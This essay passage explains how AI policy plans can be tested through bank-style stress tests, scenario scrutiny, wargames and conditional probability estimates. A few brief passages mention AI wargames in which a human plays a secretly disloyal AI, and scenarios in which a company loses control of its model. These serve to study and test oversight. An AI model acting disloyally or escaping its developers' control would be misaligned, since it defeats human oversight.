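Friedman objected that Plan A assumed the political change that a stress test should have put in doubt. American bank supervisors avoid this problem by choosing the conditions of their stress tests themselves. Michael Barr, who was then working at the Treasury, recalled in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that the tests began in 2009 as an improvised attempt to restore confidence in the banks during the financial crisis.

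### How the Federal Reserve tests a bank

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, tests every year whether large banks could keep lending through a severe recession that it designs. Its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) gives paths for 28 economic variables up to early 2029. In the recession it describes, investors suddenly lose their appetite for risk, and share prices fall 58 percent in three quarters. Unemployment climbs from 4.5 percent to 10 percent by the third quarter of 2027. House prices fall 30 percent and commercial property prices 39 percent. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden shock to market prices, and some must absorb the default of the trading partner that would cost them most.

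Each bank supplies data on its loans, investments and finances. The Federal Reserve uses this data and its scenario in its own models to estimate the bank's losses, income and expenses, and therefore how much capital the bank would have left. The main measure is the common equity tier 1 ratio, which is roughly the shareholders' money in the bank as a percentage of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The legal minimum is 4.5 percent.

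Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12.8 billion of capital, a ratio of 12.8 percent. During the recession it loses $7 billion on bad loans but earns $5.4 billion from its other business. Ignoring taxes and dividends, it ends up with $11.2 billion, or 11.2 percent. Very large losses can do modest damage to capital because income offsets much of them.

Those are the aggregate ratios of the 32 banks in the 2026 test, before the recession and at its lowest point. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected nearly $708 billion of losses, with every bank staying above the minimum. Credit cards accounted for about $200 billion of the losses and business loans for about $160 billion, according to the Federal Reserve's announcement.

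Passing a stress test means that a bank would stay above the capital minimum in the tested recession, if the models are right about how the recession would affect it. It doesn't mean that such a recession is likely. The Federal Reserve writes that its scenarios "are not Federal Reserve forecasts". This applies to the mild baseline scenario as well as the severe one, although the baseline stays close to the average of private forecasts.

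The severe scenario would also make a strange forecast, because the Federal Reserve designs it to be harsher when the economy is doing well. Unemployment peaked at 10 percent in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios, but it rose further in the 2025 scenario because it started lower. A forecaster wouldn't predict a larger rise in unemployment just because fewer people were out of work, but a supervisor may well want banks to build up capital in good years.

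Stress test results normally affect a bank's capital requirement whether or not a recession comes. American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains that the requirement combines the 4.5 percent minimum with a buffer of at least 2.5 percent that depends on the bank's stress test, plus surcharges for the most important banks. In 2026, however, the Federal Reserve left existing requirements in place until 2027 while it revised its models.

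### How much a pass depends on the test

The hypothetical recession in the Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test lowered banks' aggregate capital ratio by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 in the 2025 test, even though it caused heavier loan losses. According to the Federal Reserve's breakdown, loan losses lowered the ratio by about 0.2 points more than in 2025 and smaller gains on securities lowered it by another 0.2, but higher interest income added 0.5.

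Part of that income came from the banks' stronger recent business and part from the scenario. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell to 1 percent in the 2025 test but only to 2.3 percent in 2026, and banks earn more on their lending when rates are higher. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes the good result to this choice, not to better loans. That seems a little too strong, since the Federal Reserve's breakdown doesn't separate the two sources of income, and ten more banks took part than in 2025. But the better result doesn't prove that banks had become safer.

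In the October 2025 *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr points out that the test also leaves out contagion, the further damage that troubled banks would do to one another. Supervisors have compensated by making cautious assumptions elsewhere. This is reasonable, but nobody can know whether those assumptions are too cautious or not cautious enough without modelling the contagion.

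Barr mainly objected to a plan to publish the models and invite comments on them every year. Banks that know exactly how the Federal Reserve calculates losses can move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, or buy temporary protection that they couldn't maintain in a real crisis. They may also prepare for the test and neglect their own risk management. Comments could push capital requirements down, because banks will object only to whatever raises them. Barr thought the result would be "illusory comfort". The proposed loss models would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test without any change in the banks, although the proposal expected a change to the income model to offset much of the increase.

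There is also a good case for letting private companies see the models, because the test determines how much capital they must hold and they can't challenge an error in a model they haven't seen. The Federal Reserve's board approved the changes in September 2026 by six votes to one, and Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that it will also average results over two years. Bao Yilong (2026), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Barr cast the dissenting vote. Bao also quotes Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, who would stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses.

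Appel's suggestion separates two conflicting purposes. A test that sets requirements has to be predictable and the same for everyone, while a test that looks for weaknesses works better when the people running it can follow up on anything odd and the institution can't rehearse. AI regulators would face the same choice. If a company must show that it could contain a stolen or misbehaving model, and knows which incident the regulator will simulate, it can become very good at handling that particular incident.

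### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, planners assume a failure and work backwards to find what could have caused it. British regulators made banks do this after the 2008 crisis. Each bank had to suppose that its business had collapsed and identify the combinations of events that could have brought it down. Backcasting also works backwards from an imagined future, but from a desirable one.

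The 2026 figures allow a crude version of this exercise. The banks' aggregate ratio started 8.3 points above the legal minimum, and the Federal Reserve's hypothetical recession lowered it by 1.6 points. If damage grew in proportion, a recession would have to be about five times as damaging to bring the ratio down to the minimum (8.3 / 1.6 = 5.2). The more interesting question is why the real answer could be much less than five. Depositors and lenders would run from a bank long before its ratio fell to the 4.5 percent minimum. Losses may grow faster than in proportion, because some borrowers who survive a bad recession would fail in a worse one, and contagion would add to those losses. The weakest bank might also fail in a much milder recession than the average bank would.

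This approach makes it harder to pick conditions that are too gentle, because the tester has to keep going until the plan breaks. It has no pass mark and instead produces a list of ways the plan can fail. Somebody must then judge which of them are likely enough to guard against.

A stress test of Plan A might start by assuming that the agreement between the United States and China has collapsed in 2033. A new American president might have withdrawn from it, inspectors might have found undeclared chips whose purpose the two governments couldn't agree on, or someone might have discovered a way to train dangerous AI on very little hardware. The team started from a chosen amount of cheating when it calculated that China would need more than a decade to benefit from hiding 1.5 percent of its computing power. The reverse version would assume that China gained a decisive advantage after three years,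 then work out how much computing power it would have had to hide and whether inspectors could miss that much.

### Scenario scrutiny

In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, the AI Futures Project challenges anyone with a policy for advanced AI to test it by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every government, company and person has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If China could gain by secretly breaking an agreement but keeps it in the story, the writer must find a reason or change the story.

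The AI Futures Project lists six kinds of weakness that this should expose, each with a deliberately simplified example.

| Weakness | Example | What the writer discovers |
|---|---|---|
| Applause lights, or appeals to values that nobody disputes | AGI should come from democratic, multinational development | There may be no plan behind the words |
| Bad analogies | Governments should retrain workers, as they did after earlier automation | Human-level AI could also do the jobs that people retrain for |
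| Unexamined consequences | America should beat China to AGI | Nobody has said what America would do with a one-year lead |
| Optimistic assumptions and ignored incentives | Countries should sign a safety agreement | Countries that would otherwise be racing will look for a way out |
| Inconsistencies | The two powers pause before AI can outdo the best programmers | The tools for checking the pause do not exist yet |
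| Missing what matters | AI companies should be liable for harm | Liability does little for a company that must risk losing control of its AI or lose its lead |

The retraining example shows how the method works. Retraining sounds sensible as a general principle because it has historical precedent, but a scenario writer has to say where the displaced office workers go. If they go into manual work, the writer also has to say how many of those jobs exist and how long automated researchers will take to build robots that can do them. At that point the policy needs either a much better answer or a different goal.

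A commenter on the post objected that the equilibrium question fails for leaders who act on ego or whim. A televised insult, for example, might change a president's policy without changing the country's interests. The AI Futures Project partly allows for this in a footnote, where it accepts that people don't always act in their own interests and says the writer should give the reason when they don't. But writers could then use a leader's whims to justify almost any plot, including one in which America suddenly becomes wise. It would be safer to apply the equilibrium question to rivals, whose cooperation the plan needs, and to include irrational behaviour mostly as an obstacle.

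The AI Futures Project concedes that writing such a story "isn't enough for the policy to be good overall". It compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. A client can reject bids with no workable blueprint but shouldn't hire a builder just for having one.

A story in which a policy succeeds shows only that the policy helps in at least one plausible future. Supporters could write an honest and gripping story about a policy that helps in one of ten equally likely futures and harms in the other nine, just as they could about a policy that helps in nine and harms in one. To tell the two policies apart, somebody has to look at the other futures, which is why the AI Futures Project also wants policies that would work in many plausible futures. For modest policies that wouldn't change the overall outcome, it suggests finding a story in which the policy matters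 and then asking how far the writer had to depart from the most likely future. Supporters of larger plans could usefully ask the same question.

A failure is more informative, but it depends on the writer's skill, as the team's struggle to write a longer slowdown for *AI 2027* showed.

The larger problem is that the people who write the plan also choose the test. In bank stress tests, regulators write the recession, run the models and judge the results, and Barr still worries that banks will game the exercise. In scenario scrutiny, the author invents the world, decides what the opponents do and judges whether the outcome is plausible. Even honest authors will go easy on themselves, because the objections they think of are the ones they have already answered.

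The liability example shows how much a stress test's result can depend on the chosen scenario. The AI Futures Project tests liability against the situation in *AI 2027*, where a company has an untrustworthy AI and a Chinese rival two months behind, and finds it nearly irrelevant. A supporter of liability could instead test it against a future in which the main danger is criminals misusing AI and the courts still work, where it might do well. The AI Futures Project accepts this and says that people can then argue about which future is more plausible. That is better than arguing about liability in general, but the story can't show which one is.

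The exercise would be harder to win if a critic of the plan chose the difficulties, or if the authors published a list of conditions before they started writing. The authors could also give the roles of other governments and companies to people with no stake in the plan, which would turn the exercise into a wargame.

### What players add

Appleget, Kline and Burks, who teach wargaming to officers, prefer the US military's planning definition of a wargame, in which people make decisions in an artificial setting and respond to the consequences. They say many people in the Defense Department instead think of wargames as computer simulations of combat. Rubel's *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) adopts a similar definition from Peter Perla, in which players' decisions affect events and are affected by them. No real forces take part in a wargame. In a tabletop exercise, the most common form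 for policy questions, players in a room represent governments or companies, and a control team describes the situation and works out the results of their moves.

Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, distinguish the story that a game's designers supply from the one that players create by acting in it. A reader of *AI 2040* gets only the first kind. In a game, someone playing China can reject the American offer, and the story then has to continue from that rejection.

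Perla and McGrady argue that games can change people because playing one resembles real experience more than reading does. Players are responsible for their choices and have to live with the results within the game. Perla and McGrady support this with literary theory and some brain science, but acknowledge that one of their main experiments "doesn't prove much". They also warn that players can absorb a false lesson as deeply as a true one.

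Their examples are mixed. The US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s helped to train the commanders who won the Pacific war. In July 2004 the Federal Emergency Management Agency played a game that did not seem to help it respond to Hurricane Katrina the following year. They also describe how President Clinton became alarmed about biological terrorism in 1998 after reading a thriller, *The Cobra Event*. Official briefings had made less impression on him. The White House held a wargame on the subject at about the same time, followed by a special cabinet meeting, and Clinton asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The money may have been well spent, but Clinton could not have learned from the novel or the game how likely an attack was.

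In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones argued about this at RAND in a series of drafts on the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games, which are games about confrontations such as those over Berlin and Cuba. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts that Levine republished the exchange in 1991 as *Crisis games 27 years later* because he thought the issues were still current.

The economist Thomas Schelling's best-known argument for the games is that nobody, however careful or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. In a game, another player can do one of those things. Scenario scrutiny lacks this advantage because every surprise has to come from the author.

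The argument supports using games to discover possibilities, but not treating what happens in a game as a forecast. The case for scepticism is strongest about the second use, because each play follows only one of a great many possible paths, the control team's rulings help decide which one, and the players remember it vividly.

### Games compared with events

In 1962, RAND staff played a planning game called SAFE six times, with two sides building up the nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union over ten years. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) later compared the results with the forces the two countries actually built. The main causes of the differences included changes of policy and new technologies that nobody had foreseen. RAND had played SAFE "for orientation purposes, not forecasting", and the players were working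 out what a rational planner would do with a given budget, so the differences don't make the game a failure. But they are a warning for AI exercises, which also run years ahead and depend even more on unforeseen technology.

A wargame's results also depend on who plays. RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both ran games about nuclear war in the early 1950s. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. Someone who saw only one division's games could have drawn a confident but wrong conclusion about how leaders would behave.

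Repeating a game helps to separate the effect of the players from the effect of the situation. In *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World*, Niblack and Kanter (1990) designed a crisis game for RAND that they could rerun with important variables changed. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis War Game* (2020) used the same game with different players, running it around the world over two years to compare how people from different countries and cultures behaved.

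*The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), by Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham, describes a well-known public wargame run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Players fought 24 games simulating a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. The researchers started with a base case that used the values they thought most likely for uncertain facts, such as whether a certain long-range American missile could hit ships at sea. They then made these assumptions more pessimistic or more optimistic. In most runs the invasion failed, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. When Taiwan fought alone, it lost.

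Playing the wargame under different assumptions shows which ones the outcome depended on. American aircraft could do little without bases in Japan, so access to those bases deserves more of a planner's attention than many other things. A single run could not have shown this. The 24 runs can't be used to estimate the odds of a Chinese defeat, because the team chose how many times to play each version. A few more runs in which Taiwan fought alone would have produced more Chinese victories without any change in the real military situation. The runs also don't measure the probability of an invasion, and the CSIS team said that studying one didn't imply it was likely.

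### Exercises about AI

AI adds a difficulty that the Taiwan game didn't have. Military planners know roughly what a ship or a missile can do, but nobody knows that about AI in 2030. The designers of an AI game must therefore also decide how fast the technology advances and what it makes possible, and those decisions may determine the outcome before anyone plays.

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) reviews the ways people have tried to think about the future of AI, from novels to expert surveys, and concludes that none can reliably predict it. Avin finds role-play and other participatory exercises perhaps the most promising, provided they are realistic, draw on several disciplines and use data. These exercises can widen the range of futures people consider and give them a common language. The review led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments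 and AI companies over a number of years.

Ross Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues later described patterns from 43 runs of the game in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Players often negotiated international agreements but found them hard to keep. Races between the teams were destabilising, and security against theft mattered a good deal. These patterns came from the facilitators' experience of the games, so they are closer to expert impressions than to measurements.

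Still, a pattern that recurs across 43 games is probably a real feature of the game. If players keep reaching agreements on AI, then people placed in a race evidently think of making them and see something to gain. This is weaker evidence that real governments would do the same, because the player representing China is a few metres away, has no party to answer to and may have come because of an interest in AI safety. The difficulty of keeping agreements probably carries over better, since governments would face similar temptations for years rather than a few hours.

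The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while working on *AI 2027*, with people playing governments, companies and the AIs themselves. It says the exercises are useful partly because each participant follows the incentives of an assigned role, so the resulting stories are roughly in equilibrium. This is a check on the authors, who might otherwise have decided every character's moves themselves. But the exercises give only limited support for the forecast, because the authors designed the starting situation and the players got their ideas about AI companies and the Chinese government from much the same places as the authors. A group of Californians and a group of Chinese officials could easily make different moves in the same role.

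When a person plays an AI in a wargame, the designers might specify on the role card that the AI is secretly disloyal, and the player then works out what a clever, disloyal machine would do. The resulting plot can reveal weaknesses in the humans' defences. It is no evidence that AIs will be disloyal, because the designers chose that premise, and it is only weak evidence about how a disloyal AI would behave, because the player is a human guessing.

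In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, whose first results were published in 2025, participants play senior American security officials responding to a crisis. One exercise begins with a huge cyberattack by an unknown attacker. The players' responses depended heavily on whom they held responsible, which is a good reason to invest in identifying attackers quickly, however unlikely this particular attack may be. Zwarts and Palicka of RAND Europe make a similar case for games about digital blackouts and deepfake terrorism in *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises*. They don't expect games to predict the future perfectly, but think governments can use them to test their options and find gaps in their systems.

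### What a move is evidence of

A move in a wargame shows that someone with that role and that information thought it was worth making. How much more we can conclude depends on the question. If a player representing China hides chips in a way that the American team's inspection plan can't detect, the plan has a flaw. This is true even if the player imitated a Chinese official badly, because the method would work for anyone. If the player instead accepts the American offer, the value of the result depends almost entirely on how closely the player imitated a Chinese official.

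Finding a problem is therefore worth more than failing to find one, and repetition makes this clearer. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a group of players will think of a certain way to cheat. The chance that at least one of 25 independent groups thinks of it is

1 − 0.9²⁵ = 0.93

If each group has a 2 percent chance of finding a particular way to cheat, the chance that at least one of 25 independent groups finds it is 1 − 0.98²⁵ = 0.40. So 25 exercises will probably turn up most of the obvious ways to cheat, but will miss many of the clever ones. Real groups do worse because they share designers, background and sometimes players, so they are not independent. Players also have only an afternoon to look for a method, while a government that wanted to cheat could spend years.

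Even if none of 20 groups breaks an agreement in a wargame, the chance that a similar group would break it could still be as high as 14 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. That range applies to similar groups of players, not to the governments of the United States and China.

A wargame of this sort could test the part of Plan A that its authors assumed. Players would represent the president, Congress, the largest AI companies and Beijing, and the control team would let the Americans be as short-sighted as they liked. If most groups never made China an offer, the organisers could record what made each one give up, such as the cost to the companies, distrust of the inspectors or fear of looking weak. This would give the authors a list of obstacles that they hadn't chosen themselves, though it wouldn't show that the plan has no chance.

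## What does a probability attached to a scenario measure?

A wargame can reveal a way to cheat on a treaty, but not how likely the treaty is. Someone has to estimate that probability, and the estimate means little unless they say exactly which event it refers to.

### Which event?

Suppose someone asks Kokotajlo how likely *AI 2027* is. He could give the chance that everything in the story happens as written, down to the 25 or so servers that leak the stolen model. That chance is practically zero, as it would be for any detailed story, even one that turned out to be very accurate. He could instead give the chance of something broadly similar, in which AI automates AI research, China steals a model and the leading company loses control of its own. Or he could give the chance of a single feature, such as superintelligence by the end of 2027. Depending on which he meant, he could honestly answer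 "zero", "20 percent" or "10 percent".

Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth making even when each is improbable. The team tried to pick the most likely answer to each big question, such as whether the AIs would be misaligned and how involved governments would get, and then filled in details that it knew were unlikely. A probability for the answers to the big questions would therefore measure the team's beliefs more fairly than a probability for the whole text.

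If a probability is for "something broadly similar" to a scenario, somebody has to decide what counts as similar. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses a workable rule. It surveyed economists, AI professionals, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents read three descriptions of AI in 2030 and gave the chance that a panel of experts would judge each one the best overall match for reality. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and can run a robot in any home or factory. The moderate scenario lies in between.

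On average, the economists gave 38.6 percent to slow progress, 47.4 percent to moderate and 14 percent to rapid. These add up to 100 because every possible future has to go under one of the three scenarios. So the 14 percent includes futures in which AI can run a factory but can't write a Pulitzer-worthy novel, and the 38.6 percent includes a complete standstill, since slow is the slowest option. The percentages are sensible for comparing the three scenarios, but finding the chance that AI will write such a novel requires a separate question.

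Even professional forecasters can leave unclear which event they are forecasting. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear whether its dates were for when AI milestones would actually arrive, or for when they would arrive if everything went "as fast as technically feasible". Its supplementary materials implied the first meaning, while some of the forecasters had been assuming the second. The team now uses the second.

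The choice can change the answer a lot. A forecaster might see a 50 percent chance that AI could automate coding by the end of 2028 if only technology held it back, and a 30 percent chance, whatever the technology allows, that regulation or a war will delay it beyond that date. The chance that AI actually automates coding by then is 0.7 × 0.5 = 35 percent. An employer planning its hiring wants the 35 percent figure, while a government deciding whether to regulate probably wants the 50 percent figure, because its own decision is part of the 30 percent.

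### Multiplying the steps

For a story to come true, all its steps have to happen. If there are ten, and each has a 90 percent chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11. Each step would need a chance of about 93 percent for the whole scenario to have even odds. This is easy to miss because extra detail tends to make a story seem more likely, as experiments on the conjunction fallacy found.

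The condition "given that the earlier ones have happened" is essential. Suppose that AI progress is either easy or hard, with even odds. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance, and if it is hard, each has a 50 percent chance. Someone who rates each step on its own will say 72.5 percent, and multiplying ten of those gives 4 percent. The true chance of all ten is much higher:

0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.30

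Each successful step is evidence that progress is easy, so a forecaster who updates properly will give the tenth step almost 95 percent. Lifland gave an example on AXRP. If AI fully automates coding within a year, that suggests it took less computing power and research than many people expected, and the remaining distance to superintelligence is probably shorter too. An early start and a fast finish are therefore more likely to occur together than their separate odds would suggest.

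### Ten steps to 0.4 percent

The best-known attempt to forecast AI by multiplying probabilities is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Sanders and Allyn-Feuer, 2023). They wrote it for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which defined transformative AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The paper lists ten necessary steps and estimates the chance of each by 2043, given that the earlier ones happen.

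| Step | Chance, given earlier steps | Chance of all steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AI costs under $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
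| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer accepted that multiplying ten probabilities tends to give a small number. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy, because an author can make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough stages and allowing a little doubt at each.

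One reader objected that the steps were correlated, since cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production would tend to occur together. The forecasters agreed, but replied that their 46 percent estimate for chips already assumed cheap AI and would be far lower without it. This is a good answer to the charge that they treated the steps as independent, though they may still not have raised the later odds enough.

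The last five rows, which estimate the chances of avoiding derailments such as a war or a pandemic, probably don't assume that the first five steps have already happened. A critic pointed out that if those steps have only a 1 percent chance of happening by 2043, then in the rare futures where they do happen, they will probably finish just before the deadline, leaving little time for a derailment. The reply was that derailments would come earlier and stop the steps from happening at all. But in that case, nothing derailed the futures in which all five steps happened, so the last five rows should be close to 100 percent and the total should be 1.1 percent instead of 0.4. The lower figure makes sense only if the first five estimates assumed that no derailments would occur.

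Parallel routes are a bigger problem, because multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps works only if each step is necessary in the form described. A commenter on the forum post *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* argued that if physical work is especially hard to automate, AI might automate research first, and the automated researchers would then automate physical work. The commenter also complained that the post gave little weight to AIs learning in parallel, although that was already the dominant method. A step with a 40 percent chance by one route and a 50 percent chance by a second, independent route has a 70 percent chance overall, because it fails only if both routes fail (1 − 0.6 × 0.5).

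Someone who disagreed strongly with three of the ten estimates could still reach a total that most people would call unlikely. Doubling the learning step to 80 percent and raising the cost step to 50 percent and the chip step to 80 percent gives a total of 4.3 percent, or 11.5 percent if there are also no derailments.

Nobody can score the forecast until 2043, but its premises can be checked against three and a half years of evidence. The premises about software now look much too pessimistic. Lifland told AXRP in 2026 that the length of coding task at which AI succeeds half the time had grown from about two hours to 14 hours in roughly a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the annual revenue of the AI company Anthropic had grown about tenfold a year for several years, and that AI was starting to speed up AI research noticeably. That speedup is the beginning of the commenter's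 alternative route. None of the five derailments has stopped progress so far, although 17 years remain. Robots are harder to judge because they depend on machinery as well as software.

Other forecasters now give probabilities much higher than 0.4 percent. The superforecasters in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave the rapid scenario 12.6 percent, and under that scenario an ability counts as achieved only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Being the "best overall match" is a looser test than completing ten necessary steps, but the survey's figure is still about thirty times as high, for a date 13 years earlier.

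The list of steps was still useful because critics could point to a row and say what was wrong with it. A single unexplained 0.4 percent would have given them much less to criticize. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a forum post about comparing people's views, recommends taking another person's breakdown of a problem and filling in one's own probabilities.

### Why the likeliest path can mislead

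Scenario authors seldom multiply. They more often write down whatever is most likely to happen next, which is why Lifland's shock, with its 3 percent chance each month, never gets into the story. Yet over 24 months the chance of at least one such shock is

1 − 0.97²⁴ = 0.52

If five independent kinds of shock each have a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month, the chance that none of them happens in two years is under 3 percent. A scenario with no shocks would still be more likely than any other single scenario, but it would almost certainly be wrong.

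Timing has a similar problem, because a step can finish only a little sooner than expected but can take far longer. Suppose a scenario has ten steps in a row, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking one month and a 40 percent chance of taking four. If the scenario uses the likeliest duration for every step, it lasts ten months, but the chance that all ten steps are quick is 0.6 percent. The likeliest total is 22 months, with six quick steps and four slow ones. Where delays can be long, combining the most likely steps therefore gives an earlier date than the most likely one.

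The result also depends on how finely the author divides the possibilities. If there is a 30 percent chance that an AI's goals match what its developers want, and a 70 percent chance that they don't, spread evenly over ten wrong goals, each wrong goal has a 7 percent chance. The right goals are the most likely single outcome, even though the AI is more than twice as likely to be misaligned. The author can avoid this problem by first deciding whether the AI is misaligned, and only then choosing a goal to illustrate it. This is roughly what Lifland says the team did with *AI 2027*.

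The same approach works for shocks. An author can estimate how many shocks to expect in a typical two years, include that many in the story and say that the specific ones are only examples.

### Most likely year and middle year

Dates need the same care. Here is an invented forecast for the arrival of AGI.

| Year | Chance of arriving then | Chance of having arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
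| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 80% |
| Later or never | 20% | |

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year. The median is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes one half. The forecast has no average because it includes the possibility of "never". The median is later than the mode because the forecast has a long tail of later dates, as most forecasts of new technology do.

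A story dated 2027 would also be a fast scenario by this forecaster's standards, because AGI arrives later in about three-quarters of the possible futures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading *AI 2027* itself as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". Alexander was speaking partly for team members with later medians. Kokotajlo's median was only a year later than the story's date, so the scenario was less extreme by Kokotajlo's forecast than by Lifland's.

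Press reports exaggerated the team's later change of mind, partly by comparing the old mode with a new median, as AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Measuring from 2027 adds a year to Kokotajlo's change and four years to Lifland's. Several reports also treated the dates on the project's website as Kokotajlo's view, but those dates came from a model that used Lifland's estimates.

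That model adds another kind of date. It can simulate the future many times with varying assumptions and take the median result, or it can run once with every assumption at its median value. The two dates sometimes differ significantly, for much the same reason that a scenario made of ten likely steps can be unlikely as a whole.

The medians have moved earlier as well as later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It comes before AGI, so comparing its median with the December 2030 figure would be a mistake similar to the newspapers'.

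### "Given that they sign" and "if we got them to sign"

A government considering an AI treaty might ask forecasters for the chance of a catastrophe given that the treaty exists, and the chance given that it doesn't. The difference between the two usually doesn't measure the treaty's benefit, because the futures in which governments sign differ in other ways from those in which they refuse.

In this invented example, relations between two governments turn out either good or bad.

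| Relations | Chance | Chance they sign | Catastrophe without treaty | Catastrophe with treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Bad | 70% | 5% | 30% | 25% |

The treaty lowers the risk by five points in both rows. But most futures with a treaty also have good relations, which made them safer anyway. Calculated from the table, the chance of catastrophe is 8.8 percent given a treaty and 26.3 percent given none. The apparent benefit is 17.5 points, more than three times the real one. If an outside influence brought about the treaty regardless of relations, the risk would fall only from 24 percent to 19 percent.

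The error can also make a useful treaty look harmful. If governments sign treaties only after a frightening accident, treaties will occur mostly in dangerous futures.

Statisticians write the forecast as P(A | B), the chance of A given that B happens, and the effect of an action as P(A | do(B)), the chance of A if someone makes B happen. Most debate about applying this distinction to forecasts has concerned conditional prediction markets. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event occurs, so the price works as a probability. A conditional market refunds everyone unless a stated condition is met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to choose policies, a system called futarchy.

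*Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an early example of the problem. In it, whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of winning an election and the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States. The market probability of an attack if Clinton wins is one in three, even though electing her would not increase the danger. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) gives another example. If traders think nuclear war is more likely if Donald Trump declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine, that is partly because declaring one would show that he was in the mood to take other risks.

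Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, also argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't help. Suppose organisers will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. A is the better choice, but a trader will pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands heads, the trader wins. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organisers flip A instead, and the trader gets a refund.

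Hanson replied that traders will settle on the most profitable estimate of what follows from each option, and that decision-makers should use this estimate. He had also warned in 2013 that prices could mislead when decision-makers knew things that traders didn't. This problem seems especially serious for treaties, since a government's willingness to sign reveals a great deal that outsiders can't see. Another commenter thought the distortion mattered more the less likely an option was to be chosen. On that view, a conditional price for an improbable AI treaty is especially untrustworthy.

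One way to get from the probability of an outcome given a decision to its probability if we make that decision is to leave the decision partly to chance. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast doesn't always reward honest forecasting, whereas a rule with some randomness can, even if it nearly always picks the favourite. A company could use such a rule for a product launch, but two governments won't decide on a treaty by chance.

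A more practical way is to ask about the background too. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) sets out the conditions under which the difference between two predictions equals the effect of an action. The simplest is that the action is as good as random. A more realistic one is that it is as good as random among situations with the same known background. In the treaty table, a forecaster who answers separately for good and bad relations finds the correct five-point difference both times. It is hard to know which background facts matter, though, and treaties probably depend on several that nobody thinks to ask about.

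### Asking experts conditional questions about AI

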